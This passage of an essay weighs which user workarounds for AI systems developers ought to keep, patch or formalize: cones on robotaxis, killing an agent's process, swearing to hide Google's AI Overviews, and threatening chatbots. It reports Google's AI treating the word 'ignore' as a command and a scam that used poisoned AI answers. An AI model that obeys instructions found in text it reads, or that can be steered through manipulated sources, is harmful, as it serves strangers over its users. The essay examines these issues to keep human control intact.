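Other techniques endanger people nearby, as when police turned off their warning lights at a crash scene so that a robotaxi could leave. The developer can't remove that technique, but it can make it unnecessary by improving how the car handles emergency lights.

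A technique can also give users false confidence. For example, typing "reset" into a chatbot leaves the old messages in place. The developer could make the word work by having the software offer to open a new chat when a user types it.

#### When a system obeys whatever it reads

If a system acts on any text or sign it comes across, strangers can steer it as easily as its user can. In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, treated the search word "ignore" as a command instead of a word to define. Google's head of search confirmed this, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026). The mistake was harmless, but it shows that a system can confuse the text it should work on with the instructions it should follow.

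Strangers can also influence a system through the information it reads. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that an Oregon man and a partner allegedly scammed dozens of women out of $1.3 million. According to the FBI, manipulated AI Overviews helped convince women that he was a professional football player. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why these attempts are difficult to stop at the source.

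Developers can reasonably let strangers stop a machine without letting them tell it where to go or what to send. Obeying a stranger's "stop" is usually less dangerous than obeying any other instruction, although Amina V.'s experience shows that it isn't always harmless. A stricter rule, accepting instructions only from the user and treating everything else as information, would prevent some strangers from taking over a system, but it would also shut out bystanders with a good reason to intervene.

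### What people lose when a technique disappears

Cutting the power is the technique developers have most reason to leave alone, because it works without the developer's goodwill or the model's cooperation. It is a dependable last resort for most household devices, like the speaker in Pinneberg, but not for a robot that falls over without power.

Developers can accidentally take away a user's ability to stop a system by unplugging it or killing its process. A speaker with a built-in battery keeps playing after someone unplugs it. If a company moves an agent from the user's computer to its own servers, the user can no longer kill the process. Both changes may be worthwhile, but the developer should provide another way to stop the system that doesn't depend on the model.

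Removing a technique without replacing it leaves people dependent on official channels, which can be slow. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes stuck behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police. A cone would not have helped her, since she needed the cars to move, but her experience suggests that bystanders can't always simply contact the company.

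#### Users as inventors

Users also find uses and improvements that designers missed. In *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel (2005) argues that users often develop and modify products, and that their innovations are important. According to BBVA OpenMind, companies that needed better machinery built the first lathes and milling machines for themselves, and users developed about 80 percent of the most important innovations in scientific instruments.

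This evidence supports paying attention to users, but it doesn't show that a typical folk technique is worth keeping. Many of those inventors were companies with engineers. The figures cover only important innovations, so they leave out failed experiments, and they don't measure harm to other people, which is the main objection to some folk techniques.

A closer comparison is Anderson's *AIPurge*, a browser add-on that puts "-ai" at the end of every Google search to hide the AI summary. Its page lists only 13 users, but it turned a trick that people had to remember into a feature they can switch on and off.

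#### Can anyone design for the unexpected?

Dix argues that designers should make room for appropriation, or unplanned uses. He acknowledges that many people consider designing for the unexpected a contradiction, but says designers can still allow it to happen. For example, if an agent keeps its work in ordinary files, users can copy, lock or restore them with other programs, including ones the developer has never heard of.

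The harder objection is that a design open to unexpected uses is also open to unexpected misuse. Dix recognizes that users sometimes deliberately subvert a designer's intentions. He also makes an exception for safety-critical systems, so his argument applies better to an agent's files than to a robotaxi's brakes.

Developers should also consider how long a technique has been in use. *Inventing New Uses for Tools* (2008) describes how new uses become practices and spread among users, a process it calls appropriation. Dourish, in *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, treats appropriation as a change in how people work, which goes deeper than customizing a product. A technique that a few people discovered last week is easy to remove. After a year, training courses and work routines may depend on it, so the developer should announce the change and give people time to adjust.

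### The swear word that removed Google's AI summaries

In January 2025, people found that adding a swear word to a Google search made the AI Overview disappear. Android Authority's *Want to turn off AI Overviews?* (2025) reported on 31 January that this seemed to work quite well. Ars Technica tested it by asking how to turn off Google's AI results, with different adjectives before "Google". Government Technology reported that the summary never appeared when the adjective was a swear word and always appeared when it was milder, such as "lousy".

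Gizmodo guessed that Google had trained its Gemini model not to repeat swear words, and that this was why Google turned off the summary when a search contained one. If so, users had found a new use for a safety measure.

In *Disabling Google AI Overview* (2025), a post on Google's help forum, a user asked how to turn off the summaries on a phone because they found them annoying and mostly wrong. The recommended answer was that this wasn't possible, but that the user could select the Web filter after each search.

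Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* gives the same advice and calls the summaries "a core Google Search feature". The Web filter removes them, but it also removes other features. In *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, Corbett (2026) describes making the filter her browser's default and losing top news stories, Wikipedia summaries and the search bar's calculator.

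Swearing also caused problems, almost entirely for the person searching, because the swear word became part of the search. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI overviews can be bypassed with this simple trick* reported that the first result in its test was a Reddit link, and warned that the trick could bring up pages unsuitable for work.

#### Does it still work?

The trick probably no longer works reliably. Search Engine World's *Turn off Google AI Mode Off?* reports that it had stopped working by the week Google launched AI Mode, a more conversational kind of search. The article is undated, but the launch suggests it is from 2025. There seems to be no published test from 2026. Google doesn't appear to have announced removing the trick, and some other change may have broken it.

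Trying it once wouldn't show whether swearing still removes the summary, because Google shows summaries only for searches where it expects them to be especially helpful. If a summary normally appears in 60 percent of someone's searches, they would see none in 40 percent of the searches where they swear, even if swearing now does nothing. A fair test would run the same searches with and without the swear word.

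People have moved on to other tricks. Corbett recommends adding "-ai" to the search, which tells Google to leave out results containing that word. She finds it reliable unless the search is about AI, but it may also exclude a useful page that mentions AI. Search Engine World found that adding "-ai" often failed. Make Tech Easier recommends browser extensions that hide the summaries, but warns that a change by Google could break them.

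#### Why there is still no off switch

Tangermann (2026) reports in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that Google still had no general off switch in November 2026. The New York Times had just reported that Google was withdrawing its search engine from schools that banned its AI. Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI features would guide students through problems instead of giving quick answers. Guiding students this way may improve the summaries for schools, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants a search page without them.

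The options may vary by country. Linternaute's *AI Overviews* (2026) told French readers they could disable the feature when it arrived in France in July, and Google says it is updating its search settings.

Google doesn't seem to face a technical obstacle to letting people turn off AI summaries. An academic makes this point in CNA's *I don’t want AI in my online search* (2026), and the Web filter already produces a page without them. Google may have good reasons for keeping one standard search page, including the cost of maintaining several versions. But a switch that removed only the summary would give people what they were adding swear words to their searches to get, without spoiling the results.

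### Four questions for deciding

There is no established rule for these decisions, but the arguments on both sides suggest four questions:

1. Who can use the technique?
2. Who bears its cost?
3. Does it depend on the model's cooperation?
4. What would replace it?

The first two show how much harm the technique could do. The developer needs a good reason to interfere if people can use it only on their own chats or searches and bear the consequences themselves. The case for removal is much stronger if anyone on the street can use it and the consequences fall on somebody else. Inconvenience to the developer should count for less than danger to a passenger, since the developer chose to sell the product.

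Developers can use the third question to identify techniques worth protecting as a last resort, because a technique that doesn't need the model's cooperation can still work when the model itself is causing the problem.

The fourth affects when to remove a technique, as well as whether to. Suppose people use one 1,000 times a year, 900 times to solve a real problem and 100 times to harass someone. Removing it without a replacement would protect 100 people and leave 900 stuck. If a replacement solved 80 percent of the real problems, the number left stuck would fall to:

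900 × 0.2 = 180

With a replacement that solved 95 percent, it would be 45. These numbers are invented, and being harassed may be much worse than being stuck, so the developer can't just compare the totals. The calculation also assumes that removing the technique stops the harassment, which isn't true if harassers can easily switch to another method.

Here is how the questions apply to five techniques. For the robotaxis, "model" means the driving software.

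| Technique | Who can use it? | Who bears the cost? | Does it depend on the model? | What would replace it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing an agent's process | Anyone with access to the computer | Mostly the user, who may lose unfinished work | No | A software stop, which could also fail | Preserve |
| Standing in front of a robotaxi | Anyone on the street | The person standing there, the passenger and the traffic behind | Yes | Nothing as quick | Preserve, and give passengers more control |
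| Putting a cone on a robotaxi | Anyone with a cone | The passenger and the traffic behind | Yes | A quick way to reach someone who can stop or move the car | Patch, once the replacement works |
| Adding a swear word to a search | Anyone, in their own searches | The person searching | Yes | A switch that removes only the AI summary | Formalize the purpose, not the swearing |
| Threatening a chatbot | Any user | The user, who may get a worse answer | Yes | A specific correction or a new chat | Patch |

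### Objections to the verdicts

Killing a process can do damage, such as by interrupting a database move, so developers might want to steer users towards a gentler stop button. That is a good reason to make the button easy to find, but not to prevent users from killing the process, because the fault that makes them want to stop the agent may also affect the button.

If developers let people keep blocking robotaxis, passengers remain exposed to harassers like the men who stopped Amina V. A human driver might edge forward until the men moved. But software that did this would have to distinguish a harasser from a confused pedestrian or a firefighter guarding a hose, and a mistake could kill someone. It seems better to accept some harassment of this kind and focus on getting help to the passenger quickly.

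The verdict on cones is the least certain. Patching the cone technique might do little for passengers, since harassers can stand in front of a car anyway, while depriving firefighters of something useful. The company would also have an interest in judging its own replacement good enough. A regulator could reduce that problem by timing how long callers wait before someone stops or moves the car. Even then, patching cones should be a low priority unless people often use them on cars with passengers inside.

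Google could object that it already offers the Web filter, and that every additional setting has to be maintained and explained. That would be a fair point if hardly anyone used the new switch, which Google can find out more easily than outsiders can. Google also shouldn't have to keep its handling of swear words unchanged to protect an accidental trick. Someone searching for the meaning of an abusive message might benefit from a summary that the old behavior would have hidden.

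Developers could train a model so that threats don't affect its answers, but this could make it less responsive to real urgency, such as a frightened message from someone whose child has swallowed a battery. Threats also have small and inconsistent effects in most tests, so the training might not be worth the effort. A developer that tried it would need to test the model on real emergencies as well as empty threats.
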